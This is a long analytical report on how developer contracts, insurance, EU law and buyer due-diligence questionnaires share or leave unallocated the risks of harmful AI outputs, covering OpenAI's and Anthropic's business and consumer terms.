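Clauses like OpenAI's can reduce the pressure that liability law puts on developers. A court may hold a developer responsible for a faulty component, but the developer can then seek reimbursement from the business that built the product. But the contract's caps don't limit what the parent can claim from OpenAI, because the parent never signed it. And a start-up with $2 million in the bank cannot reimburse a $20 million judgment, so a developer with many small customers still bears much of the risk.

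The contracts give customers somewhat more protection against security failures than against harmful outputs. OpenAI's May 2025 contract ruled out most claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits, but made exceptions for breaches of its security measures and of confidentiality. A customer could therefore claim, up to the cap, for business lost after a leak, but generally not for business lost after a false answer. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, went further in a contract it filed with its 2025 share offering, agreeing to indemnify the customer against claims over security incidents, intellectual property and privacy.

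### Models bought through a cloud

For Claude, at least, Anthropic rather than the cloud company has promised to indemnify businesses that use the model on a cloud marketplace. In March 2024, Anthropic had its own contract with businesses that used Claude through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models (Anthropic, 2024). It also announced, in a statement quoted in Durner's *Anthropic Indemnification*, that it would extend its copyright indemnity to customers on Amazon's Bedrock shortly after 1 January 2024.

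The Bedrock customer thus has one contract with AWS for the hosting and another with the developer for the model. In its terms for Bedrock customers, Anthropic disclaims responsibility for Bedrock and anything else AWS provides. If a filter on Bedrock cut a warning out of one of Claude's replies and a reader was hurt, Anthropic could blame the filter and AWS could blame the customer's settings. Neither company's copyright indemnity would cover the injury.

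OpenAI similarly refuses to cover output from its own products when that output comes from another company's content. These exclusions are reasonable in one way, because a company can't easily control a model or database it did not make. But if a cloud gives no indemnity for a model in its catalogue, checking that model before listing it saves the cloud no money on indemnity claims.

### Cover that depends on safety features

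OpenAI withdraws its output indemnity if the customer or the customer's users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) highlights this condition in its comparison of 14 policy documents for nine AI coding tools.

Suppose a marketing company builds a writing tool on GPT and switches off a filter for copied text because it slows the replies. If a publisher then sues over a copied passage, the company loses its protection under its contract with OpenAI. It therefore has a reason to leave the filter on, keep records showing it was on, and stop its own users from turning it off. OpenAI doesn't have to inspect its customers to encourage these precautions, because it only needs to check the facts when a customer asks it to pay for a claim.

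With this condition, OpenAI, the developer, is policing the marketing company that deploys its model. The condition may make the marketing company's tool safer, but it doesn't require OpenAI to train a model that copies less.

The condition also does little for other kinds of safety. If the company switched off a filter for messages about self-harm, it would probably keep its copyright cover, because that filter has nothing to do with copying. It would lose no cover for lawsuits over self-harm either, because it never had any.

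Under the exclusion for infringement that a customer "knew or should have known" about, a business that tests a model for copying, finds some and keeps using the model has produced the evidence OpenAI needs to refuse its claim. A business can avoid creating that evidence by never testing, although a court could still decide that it should have known.

OpenAI offers no indemnity for features in preview or beta, so customers that adopt a feature earliest, when it has been used least, have the least protection. It also offers none for Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

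Agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, widen the gap between what the indemnities cover and what can go wrong. OpenAI makes customers responsible for supervising its agents and for the actions the agents take for them, including purchases. Treude argues that such terms treat delegating a task like using a tool, no matter how much the agent decided on its own. That approach made sense when a programmer read each suggestion before accepting it. An agent that deletes a customer's files or orders the wrong equipment causes losses unrelated to copyright, possibly before anyone has checked its work.

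### Consumer plans and smaller vendors

People who use the consumer versions get much less protection. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which govern ordinary ChatGPT accounts, contain no indemnity for the user. Users rely on the output at their "sole risk", and OpenAI caps its liability at the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service over 12 months. According to Treude, Anthropic's consumer terms also set the cap at $100 or the amount paid.

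| Contract | Does the developer cover copyright claims over output? | Usual limit on its other liability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business | Yes, with exclusions | 12 months' payments (May 2025 version) |
| Anthropic, business | Yes, with exclusions | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, consumer | No | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater |
| Anthropic, consumer | No | Amount paid or $100, whichever is greater |

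A small business can end up on the consumer terms by accident. If a shop owner writes advertisements with a personal ChatGPT plan, OpenAI does not cover the shop against copyright claims. Any business on those terms must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from the business's use of the service.

Other consumer services have similar terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the November 2025 terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat from the position of an EU consumer. All six providers disclaimed warranties, and none gave any assurance of accuracy, even to paying users. Pandit and colleagues consider such terms potentially unfair under EU consumer law, which can make an unfair term unenforceable against a consumer. Business customers usually have less protection of this kind.

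The broadest evidence comes from *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), which had a final sample of 86 tools. Newman and Sawicki drew the tools from a venture capital firm's list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a law firm's list of products that interested its clients. Research assistants downloaded the terms between January and May 2025, and at least two assistants coded each set.

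Only two of the 86, Adobe Firefly and SummarizeBot, promised to indemnify the user in some circumstances if output infringed a copyright, while 75 required the user to indemnify the provider. In 60 of those 75, the duty covered use of the service in general, so a user who had broken no rule could still owe money. Newman and Sawicki call these users "copyright crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

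Most of the 86 sets of terms would also block or reduce claims for other kinds of harm. Providers tried to rule out negligence claims against themselves in 84.9% of them, and capped or fixed damages in 83.7%. A few providers named only a fixed sum, from $50 to $500. Courts may not enforce all of these terms, and Newman and Sawicki say it is unclear whether the most sweeping disclaimers are enforceable. But even an unenforceable clause can discourage people from suing.

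Newman and Sawicki studied standard online terms, not negotiated contracts. They excluded four products sold to large organisations because private documents usually govern those sales, and they also left out the AI clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Their finding of two indemnities in 86 is therefore compatible with the business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic.

In March 2025 CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and technology, published data on companies that sell AI to businesses. The data came from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. According to Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors generally. Only 38% cap the customer's liability, compared with 44% of software vendors. These small differences suggest that AI companies inherited their caps from the software industry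 rather than inventing them to escape responsibility for AI.

Mack also reports that 33% of AI vendors indemnify customers against intellectual property claims. She says this contrasts sharply with the norm for other software, but gives no figure for the norm. She also does not say how many AI contracts TermScout examined, when it collected them or how it chose them. If the sample was small, a gap of seven points could be noise.

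If the 33% is roughly right, this cover may often stop before it reaches the final customer. The largest developers do offer it, so many of the vendors that don't are probably smaller companies, including some that build on the large developers' models. Such a vendor might have OpenAI's protection against a publisher's lawsuit without offering its own customers the same protection.

### What insurance changes

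A deployer can also pass part of its loss to an insurer, though this has become less certain because some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary liability policies while others sell policies written for it. An exclusion leaves the deployer with more of the loss, which makes a check worth more to it. But the company in the earlier example would not have bought the specialist review even if it bore the whole loss, so an exclusion would just leave it poorer after an accident.

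An AI exclusion added to an insurance policy can remove cover for harm that happened before the exclusion existed. David Halbreich, a lawyer who represents policyholders, said in an interview for *When AI quietly breaks things, who pays?* (Zorz, 2026) that policies for professional errors and directors' liability usually cover claims that arrive while the policy is in force, not mistakes made during that period. A hiring tool might reject people unfairly for three years before anyone sues. If the insurer adds an AI exclusion at the next renewal and the lawsuit arrives a month later, the company could have no cover for any of the three years.

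An insurance policy written for AI would further reduce the deployer's share of any loss, and so its reason to check the model. The insurer would then have a stronger reason to check than the deployer. If an insurer covers a thousand businesses that use one model, a serious fault could lead to claims from many of them at once, so the insurer could justify paying for a review that none of them would buy alone. It could also charge more to cover businesses that use a worse model, or refuse to cover them.

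There is more evidence that insurers examine the businesses they cover than that they examine the underlying models. Zorz reports that underwriters now ask for records of bias testing and for procedures that keep a human involved in decisions. A company can write the procedures itself, but it may depend on a supplier for the test records. An employer that uses Workday, for example, might struggle to supply them because a judge has ruled that Workday's bias tests are legally privileged. If insurers insisted on seeing bias tests, and didn't accept a written policy on human oversight instead, employers would have a reason to press their vendors, and vendors would have a reason to press developers.

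Halbreich warns that an insurer may also treat a statement about AI governance on a company's application form as a warranty and use it to deny a claim. If the company wrote that a recruiter reviews every rejection, but its recruiters approve rejections in batches without reading them, the insurer may refuse to pay. Like OpenAI's condition on safety features, this puts pressure on how the company uses the model.

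### Who has a reason to take care?

An indemnity can make customers careless, since they have little reason to guard against a loss that someone else will cover. But it can also move the loss to the company best able to prevent it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer has 1,000 business customers, each with a 1% chance per year of a copyright claim that costs $200,000. The developer could halve that chance by spending $500,000 to remove duplicated texts from its training data, which makes a model less likely to memorise them. Each customer would save 0.005 × $200,000 = $1,000 a year, so no customer would pay for the work or spend much time demanding it. If the developer has indemnified all of them, the customers stop checking the model, but the developer saves 1,000 × $1,000 = $1 million a year by removing the duplicates and recovers the $500,000 in six months.

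The argument fails if the developer can deal with claims more cheaply than by improving the model. Under OpenAI's May 2025 contract, if OpenAI reasonably believed a service was likely to face an infringement claim, it could buy the customer the right to keep using the service, or replace or modify it. If none of these was commercially practicable, it could end the contract and refund any prepaid fees. Only replacing or modifying the service could improve the model. A developer might also decide that settling a few lawsuits costs less than retraining.

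For false statements, discrimination and injury, the contracts produce nearly the opposite result. If the claims in the example were over dangerous advice instead of copyright, the developer would owe its customers at most a capped sum and perhaps nothing. It would have to recover the $500,000 spent on the same work through fewer direct lawsuits or more sales. The customers would keep their full incentive to check, but they can't retrain the model, and each would still have only $1,000 a year at stake.

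The contracts do even less to address severe risks, since a developer's promise to defend customers against copyright claims gives it no reason to prevent an attack on people outside the contract.

An indemnity also affects what a developer learns. A retailer that wants Anthropic to pay for a copyright claim has to report it promptly and cooperate, so Anthropic hears about infringement claims from across its customer base and can look for a common cause. Retailers don't have this incentive to report dangerous advice from their chatbots, because Anthropic won't pay for the resulting claims.

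## What safety promises do the contracts contain?

OpenAI and Anthropic's standard business contracts contain few promises to prevent harmful answers or to warn customers when the companies find a fault. Their firmest commitments concern customers' data, and most of the others help customers whose products might stop working.

### Warranties

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is true or will perform as stated. A strong safety warranty would name a test and a score, such as refusing at least 99% of a fixed list of dangerous requests. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers anything similar. In its May 2025 business contract, OpenAI warranted only that its services would match their documentation "in all material respects". Anthropic supplies Claude "as is", without such a warranty, but promises to obey the laws that apply to its service.

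A warranty of this kind covers only what the documentation promises. If OpenAI's documentation says that a model sometimes makes things up, a chatbot that invents a refund policy is behaving as documented. A developer can also narrow the warranty by describing its product more modestly, which may be honest but doesn't change the model. If OpenAI breaks the warranty, the customer can give written notice and end the contract unless OpenAI fixes the problem within 30 days. The customer can also claim damages, up to the usual cap.

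Anthropic's promise covers only what the law requires. If Anthropic withheld documentation that EU law entitles a customer to, for instance, it would also be breaking its contract with that customer. Few laws yet govern how a model answers, so the promise covers little output safety, but it will cover more as legislators write more rules.

Many AI companies neither warrant that their product will match its documentation nor commit to complying with all applicable laws. Mack reports from TermScout's data that 17% of AI contracts include the first promise, compared with 42% of contracts for other online software, and 17% include the second, compared with 36%. These gaps are much wider than the one in liability caps, so they are less likely to be due to chance.

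According to Mack, vendors argue that a rigid warranty is hard to apply to a product whose answers vary. She suggests tying warranties to specific measures of performance, with retraining or a partial refund if the product falls short. But a vendor that rents its model from OpenAI could not promise retraining.

In 92% of the AI contracts in TermScout's data, the vendor claims rights to use customers' data beyond what the service needs, compared with a market average of 63%. OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter than most, since both promise not to train on business customers' content (OpenAI makes an exception if the customer agrees).

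### Changes to the model

A customer that has tested a model would like to keep using it. Under the May 2025 contract, OpenAI had to notify customers if an update materially reduced its services' functionality. A customer then had five business days to decide to leave, and had to give 30 days' notice. The version dated 1 January 2026, which ConductAtlas captured in August, still lets customers leave on these grounds.

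Because the clause concerns what the service can do, it may entitle customers to a warning when an update makes GPT more cautious but not when one makes it more dangerous. A health company could argue that an update had reduced functionality if it made GPT refuse more medical questions, but an update that made GPT more likely to answer dangerous questions would not reduce functionality.

Leaving could also be expensive. When a contract ended, the customer immediately owed any unpaid part of its minimum commitment, unless it had ended the contract "for cause". It isn't clear that leaving over an update would qualify, so a customer with $200,000 still to pay would want legal advice within those five days.

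Fixed versions offer more practical protection. OpenAI sells a version of GPT-4.1 dated 14 April 2025, for example, and a business that uses it can rely on its own tests until OpenAI retires it. In its list of retirements, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants. Previews may get only two weeks, and OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, without giving a reason in the list. A user of OpenAI's community forum started a thread about the shutdown "without required notice".

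A developer can easily rewrite a promise made on a web page rather than in a contract. In late 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for most models and gave newer ones a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch. The current page, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days' notice and gives tentative dates. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, 60 days later. Businesses that use Claude through Bedrock have to check Amazon's schedule instead.

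When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. Microsoft instead upgrades its standard deployments automatically, on a schedule it publishes in advance. The upgrade keeps a product running, but a business that missed the notice would be serving its customers from a model it had never tested. The business might not notice a change in the model's behaviour for weeks, whereas it would notice and fix a product that stopped working.

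Notice periods and fixed versions protect customers from the developer's changes, which is different from making a model safer. They can even delay safety improvements, because a company that stays on an old version keeps that version's faults. Both developers say that newer models are safer as a reason for retiring old ones.

### Incidents, tests and inspections

A useful incident clause would require the developer to warn every customer within a few days of learning that its model had begun to give dangerous advice, or that someone had found a way around its safeguards. Customers could then switch off the affected feature. Anthropic's main terms require customers to tell Anthropic promptly if they think someone has compromised their account, but they don't require Anthropic to tell customers about faults in Claude. A customer that learned of a fault too late therefore couldn't sue Anthropic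 for breaking a promise to warn it.

Customers have stronger rights when personal data leak. EU data protection law requires a company that processes personal data for another business to report a breach to that business without undue delay. The company must also allow audits and inspections, and impose the same duties on any subcontractor. But an inspector can use this right to check who has seen job applications, not whether the model scores them fairly.

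OpenAI's contract entitled customers to a copy of its latest independent security audit reports once a year. Anthropic offers its customers security reports too. Neither developer's standard terms give customers a right to the results of red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it misbehave). Developers publish some of these results voluntarily, but a customer can't claim breach of contract if a developer publishes less next time.

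Anthropic has more power to investigate its customers than they have to investigate Anthropic. Customers must cooperate with Anthropic's reasonable requests for information about how they use Claude. OpenAI's contract made it risky for customers to do their own red-teaming, because they could not "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". Read literally, this barred a bank from testing, without OpenAI's permission, whether a determined user could get past GPT's safeguards. A bank that did so anyway would also have lost its protection against claims for indirect losses. Ordinary tests for accuracy or bias didn't raise this problem.

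### Suspension and exit

The standard contracts give the developer, not the customer, the power of suspension. A customer might want that power so that it could stop paying until the developer fixes a dangerous fault. OpenAI can suspend a customer for breaking its policies or to stop a security emergency. Anthropic can do so over an attack on its services, among other reasons, and accepts no liability for what the customer loses as a result. These powers may well make the public safer, because they let a developer cut off a dangerous customer quickly, but they don't help a customer when the fault is in the model.

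Anthropic's customers can end the contract at any time without giving a reason, so they don't need to prove that Claude was unsafe. For a business that pays as it goes, this may be more useful than a vague warranty.

### Clauses written for buyers

The law firm Ward and Smith proposes a long list of much stronger terms in *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (National Law Review, 2026). Vendors would warrant that outputs are accurate and free of known biases, report safety incidents and let customers run red-team tests. Customers could demand a return to an earlier model, or end the contract after a safety failure. The firm expects vendors to resist. If a vendor refuses to indemnify a customer for biased outputs, the firm suggests that the customer use the refusal as leverage to negotiate for bias detection or human review.

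Even on this list, the audit right covers only security and data processing. The companion article, the National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026), says that a customer may not be able to inspect a vendor's subcontractors, including the companies that supply the vendor's models. All of this is advice to buyers, and it doesn't show how often vendors agree to such terms.

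The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) offers public bodies a template that deals with behaviour more directly. The supplier must test its system before delivery against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and repeat the tests in the buyer's environment if asked. It must also give the buyer records of the tests and the risks it found. If it later has reason to think the system falls short, it must correct the problem immediately and tell the buyer.

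The supplier, however, decides whether the remaining risks are acceptable and carries out its own assessment of whether the system conforms. The template also leaves the required level of accuracy to a blank annex. Sanchez-Graells, who studies procurement law, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that this makes the accuracy clause "an empty shell", and expects suppliers to dominate the negotiations over what goes into the blanks. The few public buyers with enough expertise to fill them in properly would have little need for a template.

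The clauses have two further gaps when a supplier builds on a foundation model. The supplier promises that the data used to develop the system are representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The drafters assume that the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to those data. A company that builds on GPT would be making this promise about OpenAI's training data, which it has never seen. The supplier must also reassess the system whenever it makes a substantial modification, but the clause has no provision for changes that OpenAI makes to the underlying model.

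The template has no conditions on liability, so a buyer's remedy depends on the rest of the contract. When first published in 2023, a lighter version for lower-risk systems did not include audits or corrective action in its default terms.

There is little public evidence that suppliers have signed these clauses. They are voluntary, and the Commission calls them a working document that does not reflect its official position. Wall, in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, describes them as fast becoming a source of best practice for private companies, but that is a lawyer's opinion and does not show how many contracts use them. The Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, and Bonterms, a US group that publishes standard contracts, have issued AI clauses too. A buyer can propose any of these templates, but a developer that sells on standard terms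 does not have to accept them.

Some contracts in use pass terms down from the developer rather than up to it. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements in which the software company's customer agrees to follow the latest version of Anthropic's commercial terms, which Anthropic can change on 30 days' notice. A business that has never dealt with Anthropic can therefore take on new duties when Anthropic changes its terms, but it can make demands only of the software company.

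### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act gives some businesses rights they don't have to negotiate. Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to supply documentation to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must help them understand what the model can and can't do and meet their own duties under the Act. An annex sets the minimum contents, including the uses the developer accepts and the type and origin of the model's training data.

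That list doesn't include red-teaming results. Developers of the most powerful models must document such tests for the EU's AI Office, which supervises them, but not for customers. Developers can also protect their trade secrets. The documentation duty doesn't apply to openly licensed models whose parameters are public, unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk. Only companies that build AI systems are entitled to the documentation, so an employer that buys a finished recruitment tool can't demand it.

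This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. A fine may lead a developer to write better documentation, but, as Punzi and colleagues note, the company that built the product is still responsible for the whole of a high-risk system.

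Article 25(4) comes closer to a contractual right. It requires a company that builds a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the builder needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The article is part of the high-risk rules that legislators postponed, so it won't apply to recruitment tools until December 2027. It includes no audit right and no standard for how much access is enough. A developer might argue that its standard terms and published documentation already count as the written agreement.

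Under Article 89(2) of the EU AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office that its developer has broken the Act. They have to describe the facts and say which rules they think the developer broke. A complaint could lead to an investigation, but not to compensation for the complainant. A small company may also hesitate to report a supplier that can end its contract on 30 days' notice. No company appears to have made such a complaint public.

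### A customer asks for an audit

A hypothetical 15-person Dutch company sells GPT-based software for screening job applications. It accepted OpenAI's May 2025 terms by clicking "I agree" and pays OpenAI €30,000 a year. A hospital group now offers the company a contract worth €150,000 a year, on condition that the group can inspect the software and any AI model inside it for bias every year.

The vendor can show the hospital's inspectors its own prompts, filters and logs. It can't show them OpenAI's records, because OpenAI never gave it access to them. It could ask for access, but it is probably too small a customer to get individual terms. The vendor also can't pass on OpenAI's yearly security report, because the contract makes the report confidential and doesn't list the vendor's customers among those who may see it.

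A careful vendor would offer an inspection that excludes the model, and might lose the sale. This one signs without that exclusion and hopes that nobody will ask about the model. Eight months later, the hospital notices that applicants who took time off to raise children are getting low scores. Its inspectors find nothing in the vendor's prompts to explain this, so they ask how OpenAI tested the model for bias. The vendor can't answer, so it has broken its contract. The hospital can claim damages from the vendor, but the vendor can't recover them from OpenAI, which did not promise an inspection.

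| What the hospital wants | What the vendor can provide | What only OpenAI could provide |
|---|---|---|
| To see how the software uses the model | Prompts, filters and logs | Nothing further |
| To check who handles applicants' data | Its own records, and the audit rights that EU law makes it obtain from OpenAI | OpenAI's internal records |
| Evidence about bias | Tests of the finished software | Unpublished tests of the model |
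| To know why the model is biased | A guess | Training data and methods |
| A correction | A filter, new instructions or a different model | A retrained model |

OpenAI has to accept data protection duties because the law makes each company impose the same duties on the next one. No equivalent rule yet requires the vendor to put the hospital's questions about bias to OpenAI. From December 2027, the vendor could use Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act to ask OpenAI for the information it needs to comply with the Act. That would improve the vendor's bargaining position, but it would not entitle the hospital to inspect anything at OpenAI.

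The hospital may not need to. It could submit pairs of invented CVs that differ only in a career break and compare the scores. If the CVs with breaks scored lower, the vendor could remove employment dates before sending the CVs to GPT, then repeat the test. That might satisfy the hospital, and neither the hospital nor the vendor would be contractually required to tell OpenAI what it had found.

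## Do businesses check models before they buy them?

The hospital in that example tested its hiring software only after the scores began to look wrong. A more careful buyer would have run the same test before signing. Many large organisations check suppliers before signing and during the contract, a procedure known as vendor due diligence, but they designed much of it to protect their own data.

### A purchase, step by step

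Take an insurer that wants software to answer customers' questions about their claims. A software company offers it an assistant built on GPT. The insurer's checks might run as follows, if it took the advice that lawyers give buyers in the National Law Review:

1. The insurer lists the data that the vendor would receive, and considers whether invented records would do instead of real ones.
2. Its security team sends the vendor a questionnaire.
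3. It reads the vendor's documents, including security certificates, bias assessments and red-teaming results. It also checks that the tests fit the planned use, because a model that passed as a consumer chatbot may still be unsuitable for medical decisions.
4. It tries the product, and tests the vendor's safeguards instead of taking them on faith.
5. A committee approves the purchase, often with conditions. A weakness in the vendor's security becomes a promise in the contract, and a weakness in the model's performance becomes a standard that the product must meet before the insurer accepts it.
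6. After launch, staff monitor the assistant and review major updates.

OpenAI takes no part in most of these steps, and at the third the vendor can usually pass on only what OpenAI has published or chosen to share. The insurer doesn't learn for itself how the model behaves until the trial.

A trial of ordinary size can miss rare harmful answers. Suppose the insurer's staff put 300 typical questions to the assistant and find no harmful answers. If 1% of answers were harmful, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. But if one answer in 200 were harmful, the staff would still have a 22% chance of finding none. At that rate, 20,000 questions a month would produce 100 harmful answers. To be equally confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, the staff would have to check about 30,000 answers and find none harmful.

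Typical questions would also tell the insurer very little about severe risk.

Patel, who writes about AI governance in large companies, advises companies in *How to Govern Externally Provided AI* to run such trials before signing large contracts and to keep testing afterwards. Patel considers questionnaires and contracts necessary but warns that they can give an impression of control without reducing the worst risks. They describe the product as it was on one day, and a vendor may later add an AI feature to software that the customer approved years ago. Unless the customer has a rule for reviewing approved software again, nobody will check the new feature.

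### What the questionnaires cover

American universities often use the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit, or HECVAT, a workbook of questions for technology suppliers. EDUCAUSE, the association that publishes it, says it covers cybersecurity, privacy, accessibility and compliance (*Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*). The current edition has 321 questions, according to *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide by SaltyCloud, which sells software for managing these assessments.

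| Part of HECVAT 4 | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 69 | 21% |
| AI | 32 | 10% |
| Accessibility for disabled users | 19 | 6% |
| The vendor's organisation, product and infrastructure, and special cases such as health records | 201 | 63% |

So even if every AI question were about output safety, such questions would make up only a tenth of the total. But many of them are about security too. SaltyCloud lists 22 topics for the AI questions, not counting a general description of what the AI does. On a rough sort, 11 concern the security of data and systems, such as whether the vendor trains on a university's data and who has access to the training set. Another seven concern management and record-keeping, such as written policies and staff training.

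That leaves four topics about how the AI behaves in use: whether someone can switch it off quickly, whether the vendor screens harmful inputs, whether a person reviews sensitive actions, and how the vendor tunes and validates the model. (SaltyCloud mentions bias controls in a summary, but not in the detailed list.) None of the 22 topics is about severe risk. A few of these classifications are debatable, since limits on what an AI can do with other software protect both data and users, but security would still cover many more topics than any other category.

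HECVAT also gives heavy weight to questions that don't test whether a model's answers are safe. HECVAT Pro's *Default AI Permission Restrictions*, part of a consultancy's guide to the questions, covers whether a language model starts with minimal access to data and systems. That question is rated critical and has a weight of 10. *Watermarking ML Training Data*, from the same guide, explains a question with the same rating and weight, about whether the vendor hides markers in its training data so that it can prove theft. The markers may protect the vendor's property, but they don't help a student who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot.

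A vendor answers the AI questions only if it reports that its product has AI features or will have them within 12 months. In its completed *HECVAT*, LiquidFiles, which sells file-transfer software, reported no AI and so marked every AI question "Not Applicable". That makes sense for a product without AI, but a vendor that overlooked or concealed a small AI feature would skip the same questions.

The University of Massachusetts system requires every supplier of AI products to complete a HECVAT questionnaire. This gives them a strong reason to prepare good answers, but most of the answers will concern how they handle the university's data.

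Businesses outside education can use a questionnaire from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The latest version, dated 23 June 2026, has 320 questions based on 247 recommended controls in 18 subject areas, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026). The alliance wrote it for model developers as well as the companies that build on models, so a customer could send it to OpenAI.

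The latest version has a new area called Model Security, with 13 controls that cover tampering with a model, theft of its trained parameters and attacks on it while it runs. These controls are somewhat relevant to severe risk, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. They don't show whether the model would help an attacker who has an account. Tripwire, a security software company, notes that other controls in the framework cover bias, fairness, explanations of a model's decisions and effects on society, so a buyer who uses the whole questionnaire will learn something about output safety.

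How much a buyer learns from a questionnaire depends on how the questions are asked. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) gives the example "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A developer could truthfully answer yes even if its model was unsafe. The questionnaire has space for evidence, but the buyer needs someone who can judge it.

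Some buyers write better questions of their own. In Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026), the Data Ethics Committee rejects phrases such as "we test for fairness" and asks how the vendor tested, which groups it compared and what it found. Purdue's example of a good answer names the foundation model behind the product. But Purdue allows a vendor with no formal procedure to describe the one it plans to adopt.

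The ACLU, the American civil liberties group, asks its vendors about bias, fairness, copyright and environmental effects as well as security, but a vendor has to answer only if the ACLU can't turn the generative AI off completely (ACLU, 2025). Turning it off protects the ACLU easily and effectively, but then neither the vendor nor the developer has to answer questions about the model.

GovRAMP, a US organisation that promotes common security checks for suppliers to state and local government, advises public buyers to settle how a vendor will handle their data before they evaluate any features. It also suggests asking whether the model comes from a third party and, if so, which one. Buyers need to know which model a product uses before they can look up that model's safety tests.

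### How many buyers do any of this?

Buyers who have a questionnaire may not use it well. SaltyCloud reports that HECVAT has more than 250 institutions on its user list and had 39,000 downloads in 2024, but also that 63% of institutions have no formal process for managing risks from suppliers. The share whose purchasing procedures account for AI products "or plan to" is also 63%, so a university that tests every model is counted with one that only plans to write a policy. SaltyCloud doesn't give the sample or the question wording behind these percentages, and it has a commercial interest in them because it sells a solution for managing supplier risk.

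Researchers without a product to sell have done smaller studies. The American Council on Education, which represents colleges, and EDUCAUSE interviewed a total of 12 chief information officers, other technology leaders and purchasing staff (EDUCAUSE Review, *AI Procurement in Higher Education*). Twelve interviews can reveal obstacles that buyers face, but not how common each one is.

The article illustrates one obstacle with a fictional character, Lila, who has moved from a prestigious research university to Middlevale, a college. Lila easily negotiated special deals for the university because vendors wanted to advertise the connection. They show little interest in Middlevale, which can't afford licences for everyone. The scenario is about price, but a buyer that can't get a discount is unlikely to get a developer's unpublished safety tests either.

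### Banks and their supervisors

Banks face the strongest outside pressure of any customers to check their suppliers. In June 2023 three US banking agencies (the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) issued joint guidance on managing the risks of using third parties. It covers every stage from planning and due diligence to monitoring and the end of the contract, and calls for closer checks when a supplier supports a critical activity. The guidance does not have the force of law, but the agencies' examiners review how banks manage these risks.

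The guidance brings little scrutiny to a model's developer when a bank buys the model through a software vendor. It directs the bank mainly to examine how the vendor chooses and supervises subcontractors. A bank buying the claims assistant might therefore ask the vendor how it chose GPT and what it would do if GPT failed, but the bank would not normally examine OpenAI itself.

US bank supervisors have also treated faulty models as a risk in their own right. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to have their models, including those they bought, validated by people independent of those who built them. They told banks to ask vendors for test results and evidence about the design, and to rely more on their own tests of the outputs if a vendor kept its code secret.

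A bank's validation of a model is much closer to a check on output safety than anything in a security questionnaire. But the 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A credit score clearly fits that definition, while a chatbot's explanation of an overdraft fee may not. Validation also wouldn't cover most severe risks.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025 to assess suppliers of digital services before signing contracts, keep a register of those contracts and plan how they would leave them. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its supervisors a right to inspect the supplier.

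A bank that buys GPT directly from OpenAI for such a function would need those terms from OpenAI. If the bank buys through a software vendor instead, it has to assess the risks of the subcontracting chain, and the vendor has to secure similar inspection rights over subcontractors that support the critical function. So DORA can affect a developer that the bank has never dealt with. It probably would not if the bank only used the model to draft marketing emails, because the bank could manage without that tool.

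DORA's purpose, which is to keep financial services running and their data secure, limits what an inspection would achieve. An inspector would ask what happens to the bank if GPT goes offline for a day or an attacker gets into OpenAI's systems. False advice about a mortgage falls mainly under other laws.

DORA also lets EU authorities supervise the most important suppliers directly. The authorities' first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

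### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

The largest banks can also make demands that no rule requires. Opet (2025), who was in charge of information security at JPMorgan Chase, made such demands on the bank's behalf in *An open letter to third-party suppliers*. The letter covers software that suppliers run on their own computers and rent to customers over the internet. Opet warned that so many businesses now depend on the same few suppliers that an attack on one can spread to all its customers.

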